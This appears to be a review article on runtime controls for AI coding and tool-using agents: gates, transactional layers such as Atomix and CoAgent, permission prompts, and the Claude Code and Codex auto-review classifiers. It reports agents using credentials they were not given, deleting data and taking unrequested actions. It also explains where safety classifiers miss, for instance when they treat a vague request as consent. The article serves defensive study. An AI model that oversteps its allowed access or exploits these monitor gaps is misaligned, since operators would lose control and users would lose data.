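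Suppose an agent editing code asks to replace lines 40 to 52 of a file, but someone has since inserted a line near the top. The software overwrites the wrong lines and reports success. If the agent had quoted the old text instead of giving line numbers, the software could have searched for that text and refused the edit if it was missing.

Althoubi took 640 edits to 224 Python files and determined the correct result of each in advance. He then shifted lines or changed the indentation in the files and applied the edits in several ways. The table covers single edits to these altered files.

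| How the software finds the place to edit | Applied correctly | Applied in the wrong place |
|---|---|---|
| Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |
| Exact match with quoted text | 17.6% | 0% |
| Match that ignores spacing | 57.1% | 0% |
| Approximate match | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Approximate match, refusing when in doubt | 51% | 0.01% |

A check that refuses every action causes no silent failures but is useless, so the operator has to weigh the share of correct actions a check admits against the share of admitted actions that go wrong. Approximate matching let nearly every edit through and misplaced about one in forty, but it misplaced 39% of edits with several parts. The last method in the table accepts an approximate match only if it is close and clearly better than the next candidate. It made one silent error in 8,320 trials, including multi-part edits and a second codebase, but applied only about half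 of the disturbed edits.

Ignoring spacing did about as well on these figures. It produced no wrong edits because the software refused to edit when the quoted text appeared more than once. When Althoubi had the software take the first match instead, 2.3% of edits went wrong. That rate may be acceptable in a code project, where tests might catch the error and Git can restore the file. Althoubi advises against approximate matching where no later check exists.

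He also built a checker for shell commands and tested it on 9,930 of them, four-fifths deliberately broken. It caught 95.8% of the broken commands and wrongly blocked 10.0% of the valid ones. Checking only the grammar and whether the named program exists caught half of the broken commands with no false blocks. All the false blocks came from comparing each command's options with the program's help text, which is often incomplete. Letting one ambiguous kind of option through cut the false-block rate to 7.0%. The catch rate did not fall, but it could not have, because the test contained no broken commands of that kind.

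Althoubi created the errors artificially. He tried only 42 commands and 9 edits written by a real model, all of them valid, so the study doesn't show how often agents make such errors. The checker also tests only whether a command can run as written. The command that deleted users' home directories was valid, so a checker like this would have let it run.

### Written rules and enforced rules

In October 2026, Dhuri (*Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, 2026) compared a rules file, which holds standing instructions for the agent, with an enforced gate. He tested recent versions of Claude Code, Codex and other coding agents with their own permission prompts switched off. He gave them small programming jobs, some of which tempted them to cross a boundary.

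One set of jobs resembled the PocketOS case. The token for the job had expired or belonged to the wrong environment, a more powerful token was in a file the job did not need, and the documentation described an administrator's command that could destroy data. Dhuri's gate, placed between the agent and a simulated service, blocked the destructive command. The rules file for these jobs prohibited agents from using any credential they had not been given for the task.

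Three agents each did five of these jobs under every condition, for a total of 15 runs per condition. Only OpenCode, an agent running a DeepSeek model, used the stray token. Without the rules file, it used the token in all five of its runs. With the file, it did not use the token in four runs, and in the fifth it sent the token to the destructive command and the gate blocked the request. Five runs are too few to prove anything, but the written rule seems to have changed what the agent did.

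Across three kinds of boundary, agents tried to cross in 3 of 45 runs without the rules file and 2 of 45 with it. OpenCode made all five attempts, and the gate blocked every request. When Dhuri used no gate and replaced the rules file with a neutral one, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs. He had also planned to run the agents with and without the rules file and no gate, but an error in his script put the gate in front of both groups, so his results can't show how well the written rules would have worked alone.

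The file also unexpectedly lowered Codex's score on Dhuri's hidden tests from 99.0% to 67.7%. One of its rules required a special key for any operation someone might retry, so that a payment, for instance, could not go through twice. Codex applied this rule even where the task did not require a key. The other three agents had the same file, and their scores changed by less than 2.5 points. Dhuri concedes that Codex's reading is defensible and the rule badly worded. The gate did not depend on how an agent interpreted a rule, but Dhuri points out that it worked only because he could list each forbidden request in advance.

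### Which mistakes code can catch

The trading agent in *AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) clearly shows the limits of such lists. For seven and a half weeks, it traded with simulated money at live market prices, and each night it reviewed its results and proposed changes to its trading strategies.

Code enforced the limits that required no judgment. It capped order size and the number of trades per day, and it rejected a proposed change if the strategy file had changed since the agent read it. The agent could rewrite its reasons and rules for trading but could not change its own authority to trade. Zhang let the agent close option positions regardless of the size limits, because a rule that stops the operator from closing a position is dangerous.

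The code rejected none of the 119 proposed changes. That is weak evidence against the limits, since their main purpose is to stop rare large errors. Zhang, who was also the operator, rejected three proposals that had passed every check. Two would have bought shares near the market price after a rise, and he turned them down because he believed the semiconductor industry moves in cycles and the price would fall back. He could not have written this judgment as a fixed rule, because it was an opinion about the market and the agent's argument for buying was also coherent.

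Code could have caught other failures, but no one had written the checks. Four strategies stayed in draft status for days with their automatic sell orders switched off, while every screen showed them as normal. Another time, the broker's system returned a success message with no order number, and the agent's software recorded trades that had never happened. Zhang found both problems by hand, then had the software show a permanent warning on unmonitored strategies and treat a missing order number as an error.

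A rule can also be present but have no effect. One strategy file limited a holding to "less than 12", meaning 12%, but the software stored a 20% holding as 0.2, so the rule would never have stopped a purchase. The agent's nightly review found the mistake, and Zhang approved the correction.

### When nobody wrote the rule

Fixed rules cover only what someone thought to write down. Afoud and Wu (2026) acknowledge in *VReAct* that their own gates pass any error the rules don't express. Good rules are also hard to write. Dantas and colleagues report that when language models translated plain-language instructions into a formal planning language on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning.

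The objection is much stronger against lists of forbidden actions than against limits that block everything not explicitly allowed. When an agent confused a home directory with a temporary folder, OpenAI's sandbox stopped the deletion without anyone having to foresee the mistake, because the home directory was not on the list of writable places. The airline gate can work the same way if its rule states when cancellation is allowed and refuses every other case. It would then also refuse some legitimate but unusual requests, such as one from a customer whose flight the airline itself has moved.

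Stricter rules may also leave the task undone. Dantas and colleagues describe a single study in which a system blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues say the study needs replication. The airline gates raised the success rate on a related benchmark, so stricter rules don't always lead to such poor results.

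Rules about which bookings can be cancelled don't stop an agent from choosing the wrong one. If a customer has two bookings that both qualify for cancellation and the agent cancels the one she wanted to keep, the credential is valid and the policy allows the change, so the gate lets it through.

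## How can an effect be held back or undone until the work is checked?

An agent that cancels the wrong booking does little harm if somebody notices before the cancellation takes effect, or if the airline can still reinstate the booking. Engineers who build databases and distributed systems have spent decades developing techniques for holding back or reversing effects. Some of these need only a feature of one tool, while others need a software layer between the agent and all its tools that controls when each effect becomes final.

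### Dry runs, snapshots, delays and keys

A dry run reports what a command would do without doing it. For example, Git's command for removing untracked files has an option that only lists the files it would remove. In the alleged Claude Code case, a dry run that followed folder junctions as the deletion did would have listed the live files before the agent deleted them. The tool has to offer a dry run, though, and the list goes out of date if the files change before the real command runs.

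A snapshot of the data from before the agent acted has to be stored where the agent's commands can't reach it, unlike the backups at PocketOS. Some data is also harder to copy often. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that lets several agents work on one system at the same time and keeps a copy of files and simple records after every change. Lyu and colleagues consider copying a whole database that often too resource-intensive to be practical.

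Delayed deletion takes data out of use immediately but destroys it only after a waiting period, such as the 48 hours Railway now applies to volumes. The agent shouldn't be able to end that period early, because its next clean-up command could then permanently delete the data.

An idempotency key stops a repeated request from taking effect twice. Suppose an agent asks a payment service to charge a customer €80, and the connection drops before the reply arrives. The agent can't tell whether the charge went through, and if it tries again the customer may pay twice. If both requests carry the same unique key, the service recognises the second as a repeat and returns the original result without charging again. The software around the agent should supply the key, because a model that writes a new request for the retry might also write a new key.

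Some requests are safe to repeat without a key. Lyu and colleagues distinguish changes that set a value from changes that build on what is already there. Setting a phone number to the same value twice has the same effect as setting it once, but adding a note to a customer's file twice leaves two notes.

### Sagas

A database normally runs a job as a transaction, so all its changes take effect together or none do. A long transaction holds on to parts of the database while it runs, and shorter jobs that need those parts have to wait. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, which they named a saga. Other jobs can run between the steps. The database guarantees that it will either finish every step or run compensating transactions to amend the steps that finished.

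In a saga, each step Tᵢ has a compensating action Cᵢ. If the saga fails after j steps, it runs the compensating actions in reverse order, from Cⱼ to C₁. This order matters when a later step depends on an earlier one. For example, an agent that opened a customer account and then placed an order on it should cancel the order before closing the account. When steps don't depend on each other, the order can be looser, and Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern* notes that a system may be able to run some of the undo steps in parallel.

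According to *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, a compensating action leaves the data consistent, but not necessarily in the state it would have reached if the original transaction had never run. Suppose an agent cuts a product's price by mistake and a customer buys the product before anyone notices. Compensation raises the price again and keeps the purchase, whereas restoring an earlier snapshot would erase the purchase too.

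Agents make the problem of long transactions worse, because a model may spend minutes working between one change and the next. Lyu and colleagues ran pairs of agents on the same data under traditional locks, which make one agent wait while another is using a record. The pairs deadlocked, with each agent waiting for the other, an average of 0.81 times per trial. They finished only 1.04 times as fast as agents that worked one after the other.

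*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) adds saga-style recovery to existing agents. RAC logs every tool call. When a call fails, RAC retries it if the fault looks temporary, and then asks a model to find an alternative tool. If neither works, it goes backwards through the log and runs a compensating action for each completed call. It adds a summary of what it undid to the agent's prompt, so that the agent doesn't charge a change fee for a flight change that RAC has reversed.

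RAC relies on pairs of actions in which one reverses the other, such as "book flight" and "cancel flight". Developers can list these pairs in the agent's settings or in a label on the tool, using an extension to the Model Context Protocol. If they haven't, RAC uses a model to infer them.

In one test, agents had to book flights for three people. The third booking failed by design, so the agents were supposed to cancel the first two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC did this in two of three runs. SagaLLM, an earlier system in which a model plans the whole task and its recovery in advance, did so in one, and an ordinary agent in none. With the stronger GPT-5.4, all three systems failed every run. Three runs are too few to rank the systems, and Perera and colleagues had to repair SagaLLM's published code to use it. On another task that had no solution, SagaLLM ran about 34,000 unnecessary compensating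 actions when they removed its limits on planning rounds and text.

If RAC can't find a compensating action for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues defend this with the example of a command that prints text, which has no compensating action and doesn't need one. But sending an email has no compensating action either, so RAC would treat it as harmless. Waghmare and Sufi's default of counting an unclassified tool as irreversible seems safer, though it would stop more ordinary work.

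### Try, confirm, cancel

A saga makes real bookings and cancels them if something goes wrong, and cancelling can cost money. In try-confirm-cancel, each service first makes a provisional reservation and finalises it only on request. *Atomic Distributed Transactions* (Pardon and Pautasso, 2014) gives the example of a traveller who needs two connecting flights from different airlines.

1. Try: the booking software reserves a seat with each airline. Each airline returns a link to the reservation and the time at which it expires.
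2. Confirm: if both airlines have seats, the software sends each a confirmation, and the airlines take payment.
3. Cancel: if one airline has no seat, the software cancels the reservation with the other.

If the booking software crashes and sends nothing more, each airline releases its seat when the reservation expires, so the whole trip is cancelled by default. If the reply to a confirmation gets lost, the software can send the confirmation again without buying a second seat.

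The method can still fail while the confirmations are going out. If one airline confirms and the other's reservation has just expired, the traveller has paid for half a trip, and a person has to sort it out. Pardon and Pautasso suggest that the software give up before confirming anything if a reservation is close to expiring.

A larger obstacle is that every service involved has to offer provisional reservations. Many travel companies could, but an ordinary mail server cannot send an email provisionally.

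### How Atomix decides when an effect becomes final

Atomix, the system by Mohammadi and colleagues that holds an email and tells the agent it is queued, combines several of these techniques and works with tools that don't support them. Each tool gets an adapter, a short piece of code that intercepts calls to the tool. For each call, the adapter identifies the records it touches, assigns a class of effect, creates an idempotency key and, where possible, supplies a compensating action.

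A piece of work then goes through five stages.

1. Open. Atomix starts a transaction for calls that should succeed or fail together, usually one phase of the agent's work.
2. Record. For each call, it notes what the agent read and what the call changes, and then runs the call or holds it.
3. Seal. When every call has returned or stopped, the software around the agent declares the list of effects complete. Atomix aborts the transaction if another effect turns up later, since any check would have missed it.
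4. Check. Atomix waits until no earlier work on the same records can still arrive. It then tests whether anything the agent read has changed in the meantime, and runs any extra check that the operator has added.
5. Commit or abort.

The class of effect determines what happens to a call.

| Class | When the agent makes the call | What the agent receives | At commit | At abort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
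| Reversible, with or without a cost | The call runs | The tool's real result | Atomix accepts the effect as final | Atomix runs the compensating action |
| Bufferable, such as a change to a local file | The call waits | A note that the change is staged | The call runs | Atomix discards the call |
| Irreversible, such as an email or a transfer | The call waits | A note that the call is queued | The call runs | Atomix discards the call |

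The note contains less information than a real result. An agent with a queued email doesn't yet know whether the address works, and shouldn't tell the user that the message has been sent.

### One holiday booking, committed and aborted

In Mohammadi and colleagues' example of a trip with a flight, a hotel, a rental car and a confirmation email, the airline refunds cancelled reservations but the hotel charges a cancellation fee.

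In a run that commits, Atomix lets the three reservations through, and the agent receives the providers' real confirmations. Atomix holds the email back, and the software seals the transaction with these four effects. Atomix then finds that no earlier work on the reservations is still under way and that the details the agent relied on haven't changed, so it accepts the reservations as final and sends the email.

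Now suppose the agent issues all four calls together and the airline, which answers last, reports that the flight is full. The hotel and the car are already booked and the email is in the queue. Atomix aborts and undoes the effects in reverse order. It discards the email, cancels the car and then cancels the hotel. The customer never receives a confirmation for a trip that isn't happening, but still owes the hotel's fee. Atomix therefore labels the outcome "unresolved" instead of "clean" and reports it to the operator. It uses the same label if a cancellation fails.

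Labelling each transaction's outcome matters because a failed cancellation is easy to overlook. When Mohammadi and colleagues made 30% of compensating actions fail, the labels matched the true outcome in all 600 transactions. With labelling switched off, the software wrongly reported 36 transactions as clean.

Holding back a change during the check protects against conflicting changes by other agents. For example, one agent may cancel a shop order while another changes its delivery address, each relying on what it read a moment earlier. In one test, four agents working on the same orders committed about five such conflicting changes per run without coordination, and about as many when each call locked the record separately. With Atomix, they committed none in 100 runs. Letting one agent at a time hold a lock for its whole task also prevented the conflicts, but the other agents then had to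 wait even when they were working on different orders.

### How well held effects stayed held

Mohammadi and colleagues tested irreversible sends with a real mail and message receiver that logged whatever arrived. They set up transactions that ought to abort, for five reasons:

- a tool failed;
- the agent was trying several plans and dropped this one;
- another agent had changed something this one had read;
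- a check rejected the work;
- a call timed out.

The experiment included 100 trials for each of five causes, so every method had 500 chances to release a message that should not have been sent. Another 500 trials contained valid messages.

| Method | Invalid messages sent, of 500 |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 |
| Try-confirm-cancel, set up for email | 0 |
| Locks, a log and rollback, set up for email | 0 |
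| Checkpoint and replay | 200 (40%) |
| Compensation alone | 400 (80%) |
| No protection | 500 (100%) |
| Atomix, with the email wrongly classified | 300 (60%) |

Atomix had no leaks in 500 trials, so its true leak rate in this set-up is probably below 0.74%. Every method delivered all 500 valid messages, so Atomix did not prevent leaks by blocking everything. Compensation alone failed for four of the five causes because the email had already been sent when the transaction aborted.

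Two of the older methods did as well as Atomix, but only after the researchers wrote special code for the email tool. In a separate test with the default settings, which covered only database records, try-confirm-cancel let messages from every abandoned plan go out. Mohammadi and colleagues say Atomix's advantage is that it needs less code per tool, about 17 lines compared with roughly 50 for try-confirm-cancel. Those 17 lines include the classification, and when it was wrong, Atomix never held the email and 60% of the invalid messages went out.

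They also tested whether Atomix helps an agent recover when tool calls fail. The agent, running GPT-4.1, did customer-service tasks from the retail part of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. The researchers made tool calls fail at random and counted a run as a clean success only if the agent finished the task without leftover or duplicate effects.

| Method | 10% of calls fail | 30% of calls fail |
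|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 73% | 57% |
| Checkpoint and replay | 63% | 53% |
| Try-confirm-cancel | 40% | 3% |
| Compensation alone | 37% | 7% |
| No protection | 27% | 0% |

Checkpoint and replay saves the state of the whole job at intervals, returns to the last save after a failure and reruns the later steps. At the 30% rate, it succeeded in 16 of 30 runs and Atomix in 17, a statistical tie. A larger test at the 10% rate, with 114 runs for each method, also ended in a tie. The two methods differ in their outside effects, since checkpoint and replay can send an email a second time when it reruns steps.

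The failure rates are much higher than most real services would show, and Mohammadi and colleagues describe them as a stress test. Without any failures, Atomix completed 60% of ten tasks, so its 57% with failures is probably close to the best this agent could do. When failures came in bursts instead of independently, Atomix completed 67% and an unprotected agent 60%, a much smaller gap.

The benefit of Atomix also depended on the kind of failure. When the only fault was that requests sometimes ran twice, the unprotected agent did about as well as Atomix (73% against 67%). When actions succeeded but their replies were lost, the unprotected agent fell to 30%, while Atomix reached 63%. An operator whose tools rarely lose replies would gain little from this part of Atomix.

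### When the agent has to see the real effect

Some tasks can't be done if effects are held back. An agent repairing a cluster (a group of servers that runs a company's programs) has to see what each change does before deciding on the next one, and it can't see the result of a change that is waiting in a queue. It is also impractical to copy a live cluster, let the agent work on the copy and swap it in later.

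CoAgent prepares a way to undo each change beforehand, then lets the change take effect at once. Each tool that changes something has three parts, which Lyu and colleagues illustrate with the command that deletes a whole database and leaves nothing to rebuild it from.

1. Prepare saves whatever the undo will need, in this case a copy of the database's structure and all its rows.
2. Execute deletes the database.
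3. Reverse is a script that restores the database from the copy and that the software can run at any time before commit.

When several agents work at once, CoAgent ranks them at the start and aims for the result they would have produced by working one at a time in that order. If a higher-ranked agent's change arrives late, CoAgent undoes the conflicting changes from lower-ranked agents, applies the late one, then reapplies the others.

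The effects of a few tools, such as those that send external email or make payments, cannot be reversed. CoAgent refuses calls to these tools until every agent ranked earlier has committed. This prevents an agent from sending an email based on other agents' unfinished work, but it doesn't catch the agent's own mistakes. The first agent in the ranking, or an agent working alone, can send its email immediately.

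CoAgent also deletes the saved copies once the agent commits, so the three-part tool cannot help if nobody notices until the next day that the agent deleted the wrong database. Keeping the copy for a fixed period after the commit, as Railway does with deleted volumes, would cover that case but use more storage.

In CoAgent, a separate agent writes these tools on request, and it can inspect the system but can't change it. In a test on 71 tasks in which agents diagnosed or repaired faults in a cluster, it built 25 tools, and all 12 that changed anything had a working reverse. Agents using the tools completed 63 tasks, against 45 for an agent with an unrestricted command line. This suggests that agents can work with reversible tools without completing fewer tasks, but it doesn't show that the undo helped. Lyu and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to the growing list of tools, from which agents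 could see what had gone wrong in earlier tasks.

### Committing a belief before acting on it

Agents can also act on notes that haven't been checked yet. Many agents store notes in a shared memory. One agent may note that a customer's order qualifies for a refund, and another may read the note and pay the refund while the first is still checking. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of a transaction to these notes.

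Suppose a support agent looks up order 841 and stages the belief that it qualifies for a refund. The belief starts as tentative, and other agents normally can't see it. To commit it, MemTX runs four checks:

- The agent is confident enough in the belief, or it comes from a highly trusted source.
- The belief is still within the period for which it applies.
- It doesn't conflict with another record.
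- It doesn't rest on anything that someone is withdrawing.

MemTX blocks the refund until the belief commits or aborts, and returns the reason. If somebody later withdraws a committed belief, MemTX also withdraws the beliefs that depend on it and sets aside any summary that includes it. MemTX can't reverse a refund that has already gone out, so it records the refund as a leaked effect.

Li and colleagues tested MemTX with five models on 90 cases, of which 60 contained a trap and 30 were ordinary requests that a system should carry out. It scored higher than eight other systems on four of the models. On the strongest model, GPT-5.5, it roughly tied with the best competitor, completing 75.6% of cases against 77.8%. In 24 further refund cases with GPT-5.5, MemTX made no irreversible payments based on a wrong value, while that competitor did so in a quarter of them. Li and colleagues built the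 cases around the failures that MemTX addresses, so the results don't show how often such failures occur in ordinary use.

MemTX's rule about committing first checks that no relevant belief is still tentative, but not that the refund follows from the committed beliefs. A stricter setting requires at least one fully validated record before an action outside the system, but that record can be about something else. MemTX also gives each tool a fixed label, reversible or irreversible, so it can't represent a refund that the company can stop until it settles.

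Few agents can withdraw a belief along with everything based on it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works related to agents that keep information between sessions. It finds more research on storing and retrieving that information than on recovering from errors in it, and calls rollback the rarest capability.

### What can still go wrong

These layers work only if every call passes through them. An adapter around a "delete volume" tool would not have intercepted the web request that the PocketOS agent used. CoAgent deals with this by giving its working agents no command line, only tools that declare what they change. In other systems, the operator needs a sandbox or a restricted credential to block calls that bypass the layers.

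Atomix also relies on its adapters to declare effects correctly. Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately introduced errors into the declarations and ran 200 trials with each. Atomix leaked 17 irreversible actions when the class of effect was wrong and 35 when compensating actions were missing. When an adapter named too few of the records that a call touched, agents made 66 conflicting changes. Naming too many caused no errors and only made agents wait for each other more often, so naming more is safer when a developer is unsure.

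Outsiders may see a reversible effect before Atomix undoes it. While the agent is still trying to book the flight, the hotel has a real reservation and may turn another guest away. Atomix makes other agents wait if their calls pass through it, but it can't hide the reservation from the hotel. An operator can avoid this by moving the hotel-booking tool into the irreversible class, but then the agent no longer finds out whether the room is available.

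A transaction with two irreversible actions can also end half finished. If Atomix commits two emails, it has to send one first. If the second then keeps failing, Atomix can't take back the first, and can only stop and report which one arrived. Mohammadi and colleagues say no layer above the tools can solve this, because the services themselves would have to support something like try-confirm-cancel.

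Finally, a transaction can follow every rule of the layer and still be a mistake. An agent that books the wrong week can reserve the flight, hotel and car without error, and Atomix will send the confirmation. Mohammadi and colleagues submitted 22 transactions with invalid content, and Atomix committed all 22. When they added a content check between the seal and the commit, it committed none. Atomix provides a place for that check, but the operator decides what it checks.

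## Can a person or a second model be relied on to approve actions?

When software holds an email in a queue, something has to decide whether to send it. Fixed rules settle some of these decisions. Agent products leave most of the others to the user or to a second model that reviews actions in the user's place. In tests, both users and reviewing models let through many actions that they should have stopped. People seem to do worst when they face a long series of terse requests, and models do worst when the user's instructions are vague.

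### How people answer permission prompts

In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user to approve most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Most commands are harmless, so an attentive reviewer might approve almost as many. But when Claude presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time, which suggests that they read plans more closely.

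Anthropic attributes the difference to approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention when they must approve many requests. Many users also avoid the prompts. In June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic counts 5% who allowed every shell command and another 43% who allowed anything run by an interpreter such as Python, which gives the agent almost the same freedom. Sixty-two percent had at some point switched the prompts off or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off.

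*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files and found that the way users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80, actions ran without anyone reviewing them, often because the user would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

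According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make approval decisions, a long run of approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than trust in the agent. If a user clicks "don't ask again" in a hurry, that one click becomes a permanent rule, even though it may not reflect trust.

### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

To compare people with the classifier, the second model that reviews actions in Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer, without running the command.

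Anthropic reports that the testers refused the command 143 times (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). It also reports how often the two agreed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of those. Under these conditions, asking a person to check everything the classifier approved would have added very little.

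The testers' rate also fell as they answered more prompts, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more. Fatigue may explain the drop, or the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. The published comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

The study probably exaggerates how careless people are with their own work. The testers used an environment built for the study, so they had no project or customer data to lose. Some may have thought that a deletion there didn't matter, or that their job was to keep going. Each tester got one plainly dangerous command, whereas the damaging commands in real incidents often looked ordinary, which would make them harder for people, and perhaps the classifier, to catch. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and published the result a week before making auto mode the default for most plans.

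Anthropic's other comparison uses real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Another model graded the harm in each. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't clearly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Using real sessions avoids the artificial setting, but users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

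In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about Anthropic's announcement, Willison (2026) accepts that the classifier is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it still missed 11% of the commands.

### Why people did better in a smaller study

People can do much better than 13.6%. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people in the United States who worked outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated personal assistant through a day of 18 actions, each with a plain-language description. The day's tasks required 11 of the actions. The other seven went beyond what anyone had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

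| How the software handled permission | People | Average prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person approved every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model allowed some actions and asked about the rest | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The person set standing rules in advance | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% |

These people may have done better than Anthropic's testers because the descriptions were clear and the session was short. Another likely reason is that seven of the 18 requests deserved refusal, so refusing never became unusual. In Anthropic's study, only one request among dozens deserved refusal, which is closer to real work.

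Some of the seven actions may have been welcome even though nobody requested them. Of the 34 people asked to approve every action, 30 approved a harmless call to the airport to confirm the flight. But 12 of the 34 let the agent permanently delete the timesheet.

The standing rules did worst, although they look like a good way to avoid fatigue. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them one at a time. People then approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through. Participants may have felt that their rules already protected them, but the study did not test this. The gap between the standing rules and the model's screening was not statistically reliable after Yan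 corrected for multiple comparisons, and late in recruitment Yan assigned new participants only to the rules group.

In the middle row, the second model sent all seven unrequested actions to the user for approval, along with three that the tasks required. The people it asked approved nearly half of the seven.

### How Claude Code's classifier decides

In auto mode, an action goes through the following steps. The order comes from the current documentation, Anthropic's *permission modes*.

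1. The software applies any rules the user has written to allow, forbid or ask about particular commands. It suspends rules broad enough to let the agent run any program.
2. Actions that only read, and edits to files inside the project folder, go ahead without review. Version control can usually restore the edited files.
3. The classifier reviews nearly everything else, including shell commands, web requests and calls to connected services.
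4. If the classifier blocks the action, the software returns a reason to Claude, which can look for a safer way. After repeated blocks, the software goes back to asking the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the standing instructions and the tool calls that might change something, but not Claude's messages or the tool results. Anthropic removes Claude's messages because an agent can write a convincing justification for a bad action, for instance that the user had already approved it. It removes tool results because they may contain instructions that an attacker has planted. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier also judged overeager actions less well when it had both.

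Without this material, if Claude tries to cancel job abc123 and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier can't tell whether Claude looked it up or invented it. Anthropic also tried showing the classifier only tool calls. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had clearly asked for.

The classifier then works in two stages. First, a fast filter answers yes or no without reasoning, and is instructed to block when unsure. If it flags an action, the same model reviews the same material again and reasons step by step to a decision. Anthropic published these results in March 2026, when the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

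| | Harmless calls blocked, of 10,000 real ones | Dangerous actions missed, of 52 real overeager ones |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Fast filter, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% |

The reasoning stage removed about 95% of the false blocks but more than doubled the misses. That trade-off makes sense for ordinary commands, because blocking one call in twelve would make the agent tiresome to use, but it makes less sense for the few actions that nobody can undo. When the fast filter blocks one of those, an operator could skip the reasoning stage and send the action to a person.

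Fifty-two cases are few. Seventeen percent is about nine misses, and the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 9% and 30%.

### Mistaking a vague request for consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user says "clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes, and the agent prepares to force-push, which overwrites the version history on the shared server. The request seems to cover the action, but the user never mentioned overwriting anything. In other cases, the classifier treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

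The current documentation sets a stricter standard for consent. To lift a block, a user has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch the agent will overwrite, so "You can force-push" is not enough. The approval covers only that one action unless the user says it also applies to later ones. The classifier also enforces limits stated in conversation, such as "don't push". But it rereads the conversation each time, so it loses a limit if the software shortens the conversation and drops that message. Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee to write a rule.

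Other rules now address the kinds of loss that users have reported. The classifier blocks the deletion of a resource that holds data if Claude did not create it in the session and the user did not name it, conditions that closely match the PocketOS volume. It also blocks a forced deletion of a folder when the command gives the folder's path as a variable whose value does not appear in the conversation. Claude can then retry with the path written out, so the classifier can see what the command would delete. This rule might not have stopped Codex from deleting home directories, because a reviewer could have mistaken the failed attempt to change $HOME for a successful one.

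An independent test shows that auto mode's reliability depends heavily on how the task is worded. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 128 server-administration tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the target, reach or risk of the action was not. Claude made 253 changes during these tasks, and auto mode let through 81.0% of those the user had not authorised. More than a third of all the changes were edits to project files, which auto mode does not review. Among the 160 changes its classifier reviewed, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

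Ji and colleagues say their figures do not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous tasks. Anthropic has revised the classifier since they tested it in April. Still, the 17% figure may not apply when a user gives vague instructions for a risky job.

### Codex's Auto-review

OpenAI's version, described on the *Auto-review* page of the Codex documentation, reviews fewer actions. A second agent answers only the requests Codex would otherwise send to the user, such as those for permission to run a command outside the sandbox.

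*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates automatic review inside OpenAI with a sample of 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. With manual approval, the user would have had to decide on all 720 requests.

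The refusal rate doesn't show whether the reviewer refused the right actions. Trębacz and colleagues tested that with synthetic cases, because serious problems are rare in OpenAI's sessions. The reviewer refused 90.3% of the overeager actions, which included irreversible operations, unintended data transfers and weakened security settings. It ran on GPT-5.4 with little reasoning, and stronger models did better in OpenAI's tests.

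| | Claude Code's classifier | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | Most actions other than reading and editing project files | Requests to leave the sandbox |
| Sees the agent's messages and tool results | No | Yes, but not its hidden reasoning |
| Harmless actions stopped | 0.4% of 10,000 real calls | 0.9% of requests that people had approved |
| Overeager actions missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |

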